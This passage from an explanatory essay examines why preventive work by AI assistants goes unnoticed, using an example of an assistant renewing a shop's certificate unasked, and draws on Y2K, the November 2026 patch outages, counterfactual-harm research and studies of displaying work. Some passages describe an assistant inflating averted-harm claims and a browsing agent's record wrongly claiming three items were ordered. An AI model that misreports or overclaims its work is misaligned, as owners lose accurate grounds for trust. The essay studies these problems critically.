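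This comparison is based on how the two systems work, not on surveys of drivers. A record of interventions can't show what drivers knew about them, so researchers would have to question drivers soon after each recorded intervention and compare their answers with the record. The record also can't show how many crashes the system prevented, because some drivers would have braked in time without it.

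The comparison suggests that people will notice prevention more easily if they can see the danger when the system acts. When the assistant renews the certificate, the danger is still days away, and the work happens on a server the owner never looks at.

### An experiment to measure what users notice

The study of silent faults by Dissanayake and colleagues is a good model for the missing experiment. Researchers would hide a useful fix in the agent's work instead of a fault.

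Researchers could recruit about 500 people who run small websites, expecting 450 to finish. Each participant manages a practice shop for a few minutes a day over five days and earns a bonus that depends on its sales. On the first day, they ask an assistant to add a field to the order form. The shop's certificate expires on the third day, and the researchers have disabled automatic renewal. Unlike a real owner, who can only guess, the researchers therefore know that the shop will close unless somebody renews the certificate.

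The researchers assign participants at random to three groups of 150:

- **Silent fix:** The assistant adds the field, renews the certificate and mentions only the field. Its activity log records the renewal for anyone who opens it.
- **Reported fix:** The assistant does the same work and adds a short note about the expiry date, the broken renewal and what it did.
- **No fix:** The assistant adds only the field. The shop closes on the third day and stays closed until the participant renews the certificate.

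Participants in both fix groups see the same small extra charge on their bill, so that the renewal has a visible cost whether or not the assistant explains it.

Each person should be in only one group, and questions about the assistant's hidden work should wait until the last day. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Asking people early on whether the assistant had prevented any problems could similarly make them more watchful.

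On the fifth day, participants first describe in their own words everything the assistant did and what difference it made. They count as having noticed the prevention only if they mention both the renewal and the closure it prevented. They then get a list of actions and tick the ones they think the assistant took. Some of the actions are invented, to measure how much participants are guessing.

Next, participants rate their trust in the assistant from 1 to 7 and decide what it may do unasked during a second paid week. They can allow nothing, warnings only, free fixes, or fixes costing up to $10. This choice affects their bonus, so it is better evidence of their trust than the rating. Zargham and colleagues note that people tend to want little initiative from a system at first and accept more as they get used to it, so the researchers should also offer the choice on the first day and measure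 how it changes.

If 15 of the 150 people in the silent-fix group noticed the prevention, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 16%, which is precise enough to distinguish "hardly anyone" from "a large minority". With groups of this size, the researchers would also have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in trust, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or a difference of about 16 percentage points in the share of people who allow unasked fixes.

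If 50 or more of the 150 users noticed the prevention without being told, the claim that prevention is invisible would be in doubt. At 50, the margin of error would run from 26% to 41%, so at least a quarter of such users would probably notice. The threshold is a matter of judgment, and the researchers should set it before they collect data. If fewer users noticed, the researchers could use the reported-fix group to find out whether going unnoticed puts the assistant at a disadvantage.

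| People in the silent-fix group who notice | Trust and permission in the reported-fix group | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Any result | Prevention is more visible than the claim allows |
| Very few | Higher than with a silent fix | Invisibility costs the assistant credit |
| Very few | About the same | People miss the fix, but hearing about it doesn't earn credit |
| Very few | Lower than with a silent fix | The report itself puts people off |

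Running a practice shop is not exactly like running a real one. People who know they are in a study may examine the assistant's work more closely than usual, so a low rate of noticing would be more convincing than a high one.

The group whose shop closes shows how much an outage lowers trust in the assistant. Some participants will blame it for missing the certificate's expiry date, while others will think certificates were never its job. If this group trusts the assistant as much as the silent-fix group does, then silently renewing a certificate does nothing for the assistant's ratings, and the extra charge on the bill may even lower them.

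## How to estimate the harm that was averted

Outside an experiment, nobody knows for certain that a shop would have closed without a new certificate. A Saturday without problems is equally consistent with a prevented outage and a false alarm, and watching the shop for longer won't show which one happened. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, and two cases from computing show how people argue when they don't have it.

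### The year 2000 date fault

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. In 2000, such a program might treat 00 as 1900, which could make a loan appear a century overdue or a customer's age negative. Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting these dates, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. In a widely quoted estimate, the research firm Gartner put the worldwide cost of this work at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion.

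Skeptics soon pointed out that very little had gone wrong in Italy, Russia or South Korea either, although those countries had done much less to prepare. Many American schools and small businesses had also done little and had few serious problems. The skeptics argued that if the repairs had saved the United States from disaster, there should have been a disaster wherever people hadn't made them.

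Defenders of the repairs reply that countries which prepared little still got much of the benefit, because the makers of widely used software and equipment corrected their products for customers everywhere. Some of those countries relied less on computers, and a country that started late could copy others' methods. The fault also did harm where people missed it. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them got wrong results from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome.

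These replies are good reasons not to treat Italy's quiet New Year as proof that the fault was harmless, but they don't show that the repairs were worth $300 billion. The American schools are harder to explain away than Italy, since they were in a country that depended heavily on computers. A school that printed the wrong date on its attendance lists could correct them the following week, so preventing the error was worth no more than the trouble of correcting it. A single worldwide total hides the fact that the same fault could have been trivial in a school and dangerous in a bank.

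The evidence is better for particular systems. Before 2000, engineers set the clocks of test computers forward to the new year and watched what failed. A payroll program that crashed in the test would probably have crashed in January too if nobody had repaired it, so its owner had good reason to believe the repair mattered.

### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has compared a more recent rush to repair software with the year 2000 panic. Barmann (2026) reports in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* that Nadella said Microsoft's AI tools were finding flaws at "breakneck" speed. The company feared attacks, so it was installing fixes at once instead of testing them as carefully as before. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 security flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the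 security firm Qualys reported in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

That month several large systems failed within days of each other, and many people suspected that hurried patches (software updates that close security flaws) were to blame. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) collects what each organization said about its own failure. The evidence that patches were to blame comes mostly from the office of Senator Mark Warner, whose spokesperson told Forlini (2026), for *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches had contributed to two of the outages.

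| Outage | The organization's explanation | Evidence that a hurried security patch contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | A hidden defect in a fix from July, a surge of traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already offline | None published; Microsoft ruled out an attack and AI tools as causes |
| All flights from US airports | Installation of new network equipment, which flooded the system with data | None published |
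| JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug | The statement from Warner's office, and anonymous sources |
| A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance | The statement from Warner's office, and anonymous sources |

Citing anonymous sources, the *Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the patches when they talked to Congress. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rates that report misleading because it relies on three unnamed people and conflicts with the official explanations. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since "a software bug" and "routine maintenance" could both describe a patch that went wrong. According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), Senator Warner called the assessment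 preliminary and didn't name any system.

Others in a position to know have made similar claims in general terms. The head of the security company Palo Alto Networks blamed some of the outages on a "deluge of patches", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patches were at times causing short disruptions. But no federal agency has published a joint review, and a data scientist told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). The most likely explanation is that hurried patches for flaws found by AI contributed to some of the outages, probably those at the banks and the NSA. The grounded flights and Microsoft's email failure seem to have had other causes.

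Bank customers could see that online banking was slow, but not any break-in that a patch had prevented, and it is hard even to guess how many there were. A director at the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that organizations had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026 and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1 in 73. Most of the patches may therefore have stopped no attack. But attackers may have left some flaws alone because companies patched them so quickly, and some attacks go undetected.

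The right comparison for a hurried patch is the same patch installed later, not a system that is never patched. A bank that doesn't install a patch tonight will probably install it next week, after testing it. Hurrying averts only the break-ins that would have happened during that week, and it causes some outages that testing would have prevented.

Suppose 1,000 banks face this choice. A break-in costs a bank $50 million and an outage costs it $5 million. Five of the banks would suffer a break-in during the week of testing. An untested patch would cause outages at 20 banks, and a tested patch would cause them at two.

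| | All 1,000 banks patch tonight | All 1,000 test for a week first |
|---|---|---|
| Outages caused by the patch | 20 | 2 |
| Break-ins during the week | 0 | 5 |
| Total loss | $100 million | $260 million |

With these invented figures, hurrying is clearly right, yet the public sees 20 outages and no break-ins. If only one bank in 1,000 would have suffered a break-in, waiting would cost $60 million and hurrying would be a mistake, but the public would see the same 20 outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini quotes, compares the patches to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. His reasoning holds if the bridge would otherwise have collapsed before anyone could repair it at a quieter time.

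### What one renewal was worth

The certificate example is simpler because there is only one danger and its odds are known. The value of the renewal is:

chance that renewal was broken × chance that nobody else would have caught it × cost of the outage

| What is known about automatic renewal | Calculation | Value of the assistant's renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original odds | 0.5 × 0.9 × $4,000 | $1,800 |
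| A log proves that it had failed | 1 × 0.9 × $4,000 | $3,600 |
| A log proves that it was working | 0 × 0.9 × $4,000 | $0 |

The three figures are consistent. Half of all such shops have a broken system, so the average across all of them is midway between $3,600 and $0, or $1,800.

Even a perfect log would not bring the value up to the full $4,000, because the hosting company might have noticed the fault. A developer who claimed $4,000 for every renewal across a hundred shops would report $400,000 of averted harm, when the expected figure is $180,000. Claiming nothing for the shops without a log would understate the total, because those renewals also averted some expected harm.

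As the earlier belief calculation showed, a quiet Saturday doesn't change any of these figures, provided the owner knows about the renewal.

These values are gross, so the owner should subtract the cost of the renewals. According to the developer's records, mistakes cost $10 per renewal. The assistant's time costs another $10, so a renewal without a log is worth $1,780 net.

Real inputs are seldom this exact. If the assistant can only narrow the chance of a broken system to between 20% and 80%, the value lies between $720 and $2,880, and the assistant should report that range. The cost of an outage is also easy to overstate, because some customers who find the shop closed on Saturday will come back on Monday. And if the 50% was the assistant's guess, the final estimate is no more reliable than that guess.

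### Comparing projects with and without the assistant

A developer with many customers can measure the averted harm, which a single owner has to guess. It turns off the assistant's unasked fixes in a randomly chosen set of projects, called a holdout, and counts failures in every project so it can compare the two groups. The developer lacked this comparison when it looked at its 50 renewals.

Suppose there are 100 projects with the fixes and 100 in the holdout. After three months, 1 project with the fixes has failed, compared with 9 in the holdout. The prevented fraction is the share of failures that the fixes removed:

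prevented fraction = 1 − (risk with the action ÷ risk without it) = 1 − (1% ÷ 9%) = about 89%

Researchers calculate the efficacy of a vaccine in the same way. In this case the fixes averted about 8 failures, the difference between the groups. The assistant may have made 100 fixes to achieve that, one in each project. An owner whose project got a fix can learn from the holdout that a fix like theirs averts a failure about 8 times in 100, but nobody can tell whether theirs was one of the 8.

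The developer can narrow this down a little by sorting the projects. Suppose 20 projects in each group had a warning in their logs before the trial started, and 8 of the holdout's 9 failures came from those 20. A fix at a project with a warning would then have had up to a 40% chance of averting a failure, and a fix at any other project about a 1% chance. The assistant could give each owner the estimate for their kind of project.

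Groups of 100 are so small that chance alone could have moved a few failures from one group to the other. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 2 to 15 for the number averted, and from about 14% to 99% for the prevented fraction. The developer can be fairly sure that the fixes help but has little idea how much. The effect on rare disasters is much harder to measure. If a type of failure occurs in one project in 1,000 and the assistant prevents 90% of these failures, the developer would need about 11,000 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

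A holdout also harms some of the owners in it. In the example, about eight of them had a failure that the assistant would have prevented, at a cost of $4,000 each, or $32,000 in total. This may be acceptable for small, reversible failures if the owners have agreed to it, but a developer that knowingly let certificates lapse at real shops without asking would struggle to justify it. The developer could warn the owners in the holdout instead, but the trial would then measure how much better a fix is than a warning, and the difference would probably be smaller.

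The year 2000 comparison between countries was a kind of accidental holdout, and it shows two more ways a holdout can mislead. Nobody had randomly assigned Italy to prepare less, so it differed from the United States in other ways. Italy also used software that others had repaired. A developer's holdout could have this second problem if the assistant fixed a fault in a server that both groups of projects used. The holdout projects would then have fewer failures, and the assistant would look less useful than it was.

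### Failures prevented and failures caused

A holdout measures only the net effect of the fixes, which might have averted 8 failures and caused none, or averted all 9 and caused a new one. This uncertainty is small with so few failures, but it can be large when failures are common.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so counting survivors in a trial doesn't distinguish them.

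| Out of 100 patients | Saved by the treatment | Killed by it who would have lived untreated | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Doctors prefer treatment 1, and Richens and colleagues wanted a definition of harm that would reflect this. They start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. They then turn this into numbers by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

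benefit = average of (actual outcome − default outcome), counting cases where the default is better as zero

harm = average of (default outcome − actual outcome), counting cases where the default is worse as zero

The average covers every outcome the default action could have had, weighted by how likely each one is given all that is known about the case. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the ordinary difference between the action and the default. The definition therefore gives the same total as the holdout, but splits it into benefit and harm.

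If the default is adding the form field and nothing else, the benefit of the renewal for a shop that stayed open is 45% of $4,000, or $1,800, and the harm is zero. The shop whose checkout went down for a morning lost $500. There is a 45% chance that it would have lost $4,000 without the renewal, so the benefit is 45% of the $3,500 difference, or $1,575. There is a 55% chance that it would have lost nothing, so the harm is 55% of $500, or $275. The owner was probably worse off that day because of the assistant, but on average the renewal was still worth $1,300.

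Separating the two also lets a developer decide how much extra weight to give to harm. Richens and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor, λ, and subtract the result from the usual score. When λ is 0, both treatments score the same. When λ is 1, treatment 2 loses a further 10 points per 100 patients. Many people would want an assistant that acts unasked to give harm this extra weight, because an owner who didn't request a repair is unlikely to accept a new fault in exchange for it.

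Outcome statistics alone can't provide the split. The developer also needs a causal model of how each possible action would lead to each outcome in each kind of case. This model is easy to write down for the certificate, but for a patch in a bank's network it would have to include the behaviour of unknown attackers. Without a full model, the developer can only put bounds on how much harm was averted.

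The choice of default matters as much as the model. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard practice when judging a negligent doctor. For the assistant, an obvious default other than doing nothing is warning the owner. If four owners in five would act on a warning, the chance of an outage after a warning is only 9%, and the silent fix is worth $360 more than a warning. An assistant that reports $1,800 is assuming that its only alternative was to do nothing.

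### When somebody else would have stepped in

At five shops in a hundred, automatic renewal is broken but the hosting company would have noticed in time. On the simple comparison, the assistant's renewal averted nothing at those shops, because they would have stayed open anyway. But the hosting company did nothing and the assistant's certificate kept the shops open, so it seems odd to say that the assistant had no part in that.

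Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a version of this puzzle in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels nearby were about to attack the same camp and would have killed everyone in it, so the refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing. Most people would still say the drone harmed them.

Beckers and colleagues define an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some default level of well-being. To test whether the event was a cause, you imagine that it didn't happen, but you may hold other facts as they really were. The rebels never attacked, so you can hold that fixed, and then without the bomb the refugees live. The bomb is therefore a cause of their deaths, and since they also had a reasonable claim to something better than death, it harmed them.

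Their paper defines harm, but its causal test can also be applied to preventing harm. The hosting company never renewed the certificate. If we hold that fact fixed, the shop would have closed without the assistant's renewal, so the renewal is a cause of the shop staying open. On this view, the assistant kept open all 50 shops with broken systems, including the 5 that someone else would otherwise have rescued.

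Both counts are right, but for different questions. An owner deciding whether the assistant is worth its fee needs the 45, because the hosting company would have handled the other five for free. Someone who wants to know who kept the shop running that Saturday can reasonably use the 50, but using it to calculate money saved would overstate the savings by $20,000 per hundred shops.

The simple comparison can also mislead an owner with several safeguards. Suppose the owner pays for the assistant and a monitoring service, and either would certainly catch an expiring certificate. Removing just one changes nothing, so each seems to be worth nothing. An owner who cancelled both for that reason would leave the shop unprotected. Safeguards that back each other up need to be valued together first, and there is no single correct way to divide that value between them.

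People will also disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues regard that as a strength of their definition because it makes clear what the disagreement is about. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and Bob, the driver, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, who would have suffered much worse injuries in the collision. Bob says that with a warning he could have steered around the obstacle. The car helped Bob if the default is doing nothing, but harmed him if the default is what he believes he could have done. A bank that loses a morning's business to a hurried patch could have the same argument with whoever installed it.

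### Lives saved in disasters that didn't happen

Disaster planners can rarely use a holdout, because nobody would deliberately leave half the schools in an earthquake zone weak for comparison. They use models instead. *Shedding light on avoided disasters*, a paper published by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, proposes counting "probabilistic lives saved" and applies the idea to a program that strengthened schools in Nepal and a cyclone evacuation in India.

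The calculation goes through the disasters that could have happened, not only the one that did. Here is an invented example for a single school over the next 50 years:

| What happens | Chance | Deaths without strengthening | Deaths with it | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious earthquake | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate earthquake during lessons | 5% | 40 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Strong earthquake during lessons | 1% | 200 | 40 | 1.6 |
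| Any serious earthquake outside lessons | 24% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The work saves 3.5 lives on average, although there is a 94% chance that it will never save anyone. Nepal's April 2015 earthquake struck on a Saturday, when the schools were closed. Counting only the pupils saved by stronger walls that day would have made the whole program look almost worthless. The $1,800 figure for a certificate renewal is likewise based on the risk each shop faced, regardless of what would have happened to that shop.

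The paper lists four ways successful prevention becomes invisible. Two are quiet outcomes and the role of luck. A success can also be overlooked during a larger disaster, as when a backup saves a shop's orders while everything else is down. Finally, the benefit may still be in the future, as with protection against an earthquake that hasn't happened yet.

The method's weakness is that nobody can check the total it produces. Doubling the chance of a strong earthquake during lessons from 1% to 2% would add 1.6 lives to that total, and a lifetime of waiting wouldn't show which chance was right. Planners can test only parts of the model, for instance by shaking a sample wall in a laboratory.

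### Replaying the failure in a copy

A software agent can often reproduce the failure it prevented. In the shop's case, the assistant starts a backup from before the certificate renewal on a machine with no connection to real customers, sets the clock forward to Saturday and tries to open the shop in a browser. Engineers ran tests like this before 2000, but an assistant can run one for a single certificate within minutes, after the fix.

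If the copy's automatic renewal runs and the shop opens, the assistant averted nothing and can say so. If the renewal fails and the browser shows a warning page, the owner has about as much evidence as the failed attempts in the log would give. For faults that come and go, the test has to be run several times. If renewal failed in 12 of 20 runs, the estimated harm averted would be 60% × 90% × $4,000, or $2,160.

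This test is better than a holdout because it concerns the owner's own shop rather than an average over a hundred others, and because no real shop has to close. The assistant can also run a second copy with the new certificate. If that copy closes too, something is wrong with the test.

Testing certificate renewal on a copy of the server can give a false result. Before issuing a new certificate, the issuer usually contacts the shop at its real web address to check who controls it. The copy isn't at that address, so automatic renewal can fail there even when it works on the real server. An assistant that didn't know this would take the failure as evidence that it had averted an outage, even at shops where renewal was working. Some issuers avoid this problem by allowing a trial renewal on the real server that leaves its certificate unchanged.

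Other differences between a copy and the original are harder to spot. Microsoft tested its systems under heavy load before the November outage, and Hanson reports that the tests missed the defect, partly because they had concentrated on weaker hardware. A test on a copy can also miss a real danger, and the assistant would then get too little credit. A backup of a shop also contains customers' names and addresses, so the assistant should replace them with invented ones. If the copy isn't properly isolated, it could send real emails or charge real cards.

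To replay events without a security patch, the assistant can attack an unpatched copy of the system. If it gets in, the flaw was real and somebody could have used it. But the replay can't show whether anybody would have tried before the bank's next scheduled update, because the copy doesn't include the attackers. Similarly, a replay of the shop's case can show beyond doubt that automatic renewal would have failed, but it can't show whether the hosting company's staff would have noticed. The chance of that is still an estimate, and the renewal is still worth $3,600.

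## Whether reporting averted problems restores credit

Suppose the assistant has a log showing that automatic renewal failed and a fair estimate that the new certificate saved the shop $3,600, and it tells the owner. The message could change whether the owner knows about the renewal, how much they value the assistant's work, how much they trust the assistant, and what they let it do unasked. These can change independently. The owner might believe the message and still remove the assistant's access to the server because certificates seem like the hosting company's job.

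Most of the relevant experiments measured how much people valued a service when it showed them ordinary work that is usually hidden. Very few measured how much credit people give for preventing a harm.

### Websites that show their work

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with imitation travel and dating websites. In one, 266 people searched for flights. Some got their results at once, and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. During the wait, some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw which sites the service was searching and the fares it was finding. Everyone then got the same list of flights. People who had seen the work rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who had seen only the bar, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Ratings tended to fall with longer waits, but the display raised them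 at every wait length.

Another 118 people tried two travel sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

An assistant that reports a renewal afterwards can only send the owner a message, not show the work live. Buell and Norton tested something similar with 143 people. Some of them briefly saw a message that the site was about to search 100 websites, with a list of the websites' names.

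| What people saw during a 30-second wait | Perceived value, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| A progress bar | 3.82 |
| The message and list, then a progress bar | 4.49 |
| A progress bar and a running display of the search | 5.13 |

The message closed about half the gap between the bar and the display. People seemed to believe it, since those who had read the list guessed that the site had searched 53 websites on average, compared with 28 among those who had watched the display. Yet those who had read the list valued the site less. When the results came instantly, the message made no significant difference. It may therefore help mainly when there is a delay to explain, as when the owner waits all afternoon for a one-line change to a form.

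In a further experiment, the site searched either 3 or 36 sources, and everyone could see how many. Displaying the search raised ratings from 4.46 to 4.89 overall, but searching 36 sources instead of 3 had no significant effect. Buell and Norton suggest that people sense effort, feel grateful for it and then value the service more. If owners respond to assistants in the same way, an assistant could get as much credit for displaying fifty pointless checks as for one renewal that saved the shop.

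Showing the work backfired when the result was poor. On an imitation dating site, 280 people received a "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. With an unattractive match, people who watched the site search for 15 seconds rated it 2.47, while those who got the same match instantly rated it 3.24. Watching the search seemed to help when the match was attractive and made no significant difference when the match was average. A normal Saturday probably feels more like an average result than a wonderful one. If the shop closes for some unrelated reason the week after the assistant describes its careful checks, the owner may think less of the assistant than if it had said nothing.

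### Kitchens with a view

Experiments with real customers are a better test than those with imitation websites. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014) put one tablet in a university kitchen and another where customers ordered. A silent video link could let the customers see the cooks, the cooks see the customers, or both. Over two weeks, 328 customers rated their food and the service.

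| Who could see whom | Satisfaction with the food, out of 7 | Perceived value of the service, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Customers could see the cooks | 4.87 | 4.43 |
| Cooks could see the customers | 5.15 | 4.70 |
| Both | 5.49 | 5.19 |

Customer satisfaction was 17.3% higher when customers and cooks could see each other than when neither could see the other, and the cooks prepared orders about 13% faster. Using fuller statistical models, Buell and colleagues revised these gains to 22.2% and 19.2%, the figures they published in 2017.

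The result is less encouraging for an assistant than it looks, because much of the gain in satisfaction probably came from the cooks making better food. Letting customers watch the cooks had no significant effect on its own. More than half of the gain appeared as soon as the cooks could see the customers, even though the customers saw nothing new. One cook explained that being appreciated "makes me want to improve", but seeing a grateful shop owner won't make an assistant any better at renewing certificates.

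Customers did value the service more when they and the cooks could see each other, rating it 5.19 compared with 4.70 on a seven-point scale. But only 18.3% of all the customers surveyed had noticed the tablets. If the view affected only people who noticed it, and customers were no more likely to notice it in this condition than in the others, those people's ratings would have had to rise by about 2.7 points on average, which is hard to believe. The cooks may have behaved differently because they knew customers were watching, or the days may have differed in some other way, since the researchers switched the whole kitchen from one arrangement to the next and didn't assign customers individually.

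A smaller experiment removed the cooks' influence on the food. Forty-eight people rated a sandwich and the sandwich station, then came back the next day for a second sandwich, which the staff had made in advance. Half first waited in line where they could see the staff working, and the other half went straight to the cooler. The first group's opinion of the station's value rose by 0.27 points from the day before, and the second group's fell by 0.27. Both groups were equally satisfied with the sandwich. Seeing work can make people value a service more even when the product is the same.

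People may need to see the work itself and not just the person who does it. In a laboratory test, participants watched a video of a customer buying a sandwich. They rated the service 5.33 if they saw the cook making it, 3.97 if they met the cook but the work happened out of sight, and 4.42 if they saw neither. The researchers excluded 74 of the 160 participants for watching less than a minute of the video, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result gives a reason to think that "your assistant is looking after your server" would earn the assistant less credit than a description of what it did.

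### AI systems that show their steps

The largest recent test with AI used a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a chatbot had answered the same question before, the site randomly showed the visitor either a new answer as the chatbot wrote it or a stored answer almost at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared 265 texts that had appeared both ways. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect.

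This looks like the labor illusion, but people may simply find it easier to follow text that appears gradually, and the data fit both explanations. Answers that took longer to display in full didn't win detectably more votes, and each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question. An assistant that deliberately worked slowly on a certificate to look diligent would probably just annoy the owner.

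Showing an AI system's reasoning can also raise trust when it shouldn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers with advice from an AI system. In the second half of the experiment, participants knew how well each candidate's personality suited the job, and knew that the AI system didn't have this information. Their final decisions agreed with its advice 77.3% of the time when they saw only the advice, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning. Knowing about personality improved their accuracy by 18.2% without the reasoning, but only by 16.2% with the brief version and 15.0% with the long one.

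A shop owner could make the same mistake. Suppose the hosting company phoned the owner on Thursday and promised to deal with the certificate, but the assistant doesn't know this. A well-argued message about the narrowly avoided outage might still persuade the owner that the assistant had prevented it. The owner would then trust the assistant more, but for a bad reason.

Better displays don't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. One participant believed the agent's record that it had added three items to an order, although the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation,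 but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable.

Careful checking and trust can go together, though. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants who checked an agent's work more closely trusted its output more. Checking may have increased their trust, or some people may have been more inclined to both check and trust. Either way, an assistant with good evidence that it prevented a problem seems unlikely to lose trust if the owner checks the server log.

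### From valued work to averted harm

In nearly all of these experiments, people had asked for the service and could see what they got from it. A traveller who watches a website search for flights gets a list of flights, but the owner who reads about a renewal sees only an ordinary Saturday. The experiments are fairly good evidence that describing hidden work can make people value it more, but weak evidence that a description would convince someone that the work prevented a loss.

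There is less evidence on prevention itself. American survey participants who learned what better preparation could have saved in Hurricane Katrina allocated only slightly more of an imaginary budget to preparedness, and the task didn't involve giving anyone credit. None of the experiments with AI systems measured whether people let a system do more unasked after it explained what it had prevented. Two existing practices are closer to this situation because they involve reporting averted harm to people every day.

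### Counting blocked trackers

Several browsers and browser extensions show people how many trackers they have blocked. A tracker is code that lets another company follow someone from one website to the next. Antivirus programs also count the threats they have stopped. These counts are very short reports of averted problems, and users get them without doing anything.

Schaub, Marella and colleagues (2016), in *Watching Them Watching Me*, studied how three such extensions, Ghostery, DoNotTrackMe and Disconnect, affected 24 people in a laboratory. Many participants already assumed that companies tracked them, so the danger wasn't wholly new to them. Pilton, Faily and Henriksen-Bulmer (2021), in *Evaluating privacy*, cite this work as evidence that extensions can raise awareness of tracking, and argue that just showing how much a tool has blocked on each site can help.

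They also see a drawback that resembles the preparedness paradox. A tool that blocks the worst of a website hides how untrustworthy the site is, so the user can forget the danger. A count of blocked trackers partly corrects this, but someone who reads that a browser has blocked 4,812 of them doesn't learn what the companies behind them would have done with the information, or whether any of it would have caused harm. People can also feel safer just because they have installed a privacy tool, without knowing why anyone was collecting their data.

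Like the count of 50 certificate renewals, the count of blocked trackers measures actions rather than averted harms, and the ratio between the two is unknown. If the 4,812 trackers would have led to one unwanted phone call had they not been blocked, the count would be accurate but misleading.

This research gives some evidence about awareness but very little about credit. No published trial seems to have hidden the counter from a random half of a tool's users and checked whether they trusted the tool less or uninstalled it sooner. A browser company could run such a trial cheaply, and it would be safer than one that withheld certificate renewals, because the tool would still block trackers for everyone.

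### Pharmacists who put a price on the errors they catch

Hospital pharmacists put a value on the problems they prevent. A pharmacist who notices that a prescribed dose is too high for a patient with weak kidneys asks the doctor to change it, then records the change. The hospital can add up these records to estimate how much harm and expense its pharmacists avoided.

Rech, Gurnani and colleagues (2021), in *PHarmacist Avoidance or Reductions in Medical Costs in CRITically Ill Adults*, collected such records from 215 intensive-care pharmacists at 85 medical centers. Over 3,148 shifts, the pharmacists made 55,926 interventions. The researchers valued these at about $23.4 million in total, or $418 per intervention and about $7,400 per shift, and estimated that each dollar spent on a pharmacist's pay avoided between $3.30 and $9.60 in costs.

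One important advantage of these records over a tracker count is that a doctor normally has to agree before a prescription changes, so someone besides the pharmacist has judged the change sensible. When an assistant renews a certificate and reports its own success, nobody else has made that judgment.

The dollar figures are much less certain than the number of interventions. Nobody saw what would have happened to the same patients without the pharmacist, so the value of each intervention depends on assumptions about how likely the harm was and what it would have cost. For example, in a method Nesbit and colleagues used in 2001, a reviewer rates the chance that an error would have harmed the patient as 0, 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%, and multiplies it by the cost of the harm. If the harm would cost $5,000, moving an error from "low" (10%) to "medium" (40%) raises the saving from $500 to $2,000. Two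 sensible reviewers could easily disagree by that much and would have no way to check who was right.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the $23.4 million. A nurse might have caught the same error an hour later, just as the hosting company might have caught the expiring certificate. The pharmacists recorded their own work, so they could choose what to count. And a hospital that avoids a week of treatment still pays for the building and the staff, so it doesn't save the full cost of that week, and the $23.4 million won't appear in the accounts.

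The logs might still earn pharmacists credit, since a hospital manager with a rough estimate is better informed than one with none. But the study only estimated savings. It didn't measure whether managers trusted the pharmacists more, paid them more or hired more of them. To find that out, researchers would have to give the records to some managers and not to others, then compare their decisions.

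### What it costs to tell people

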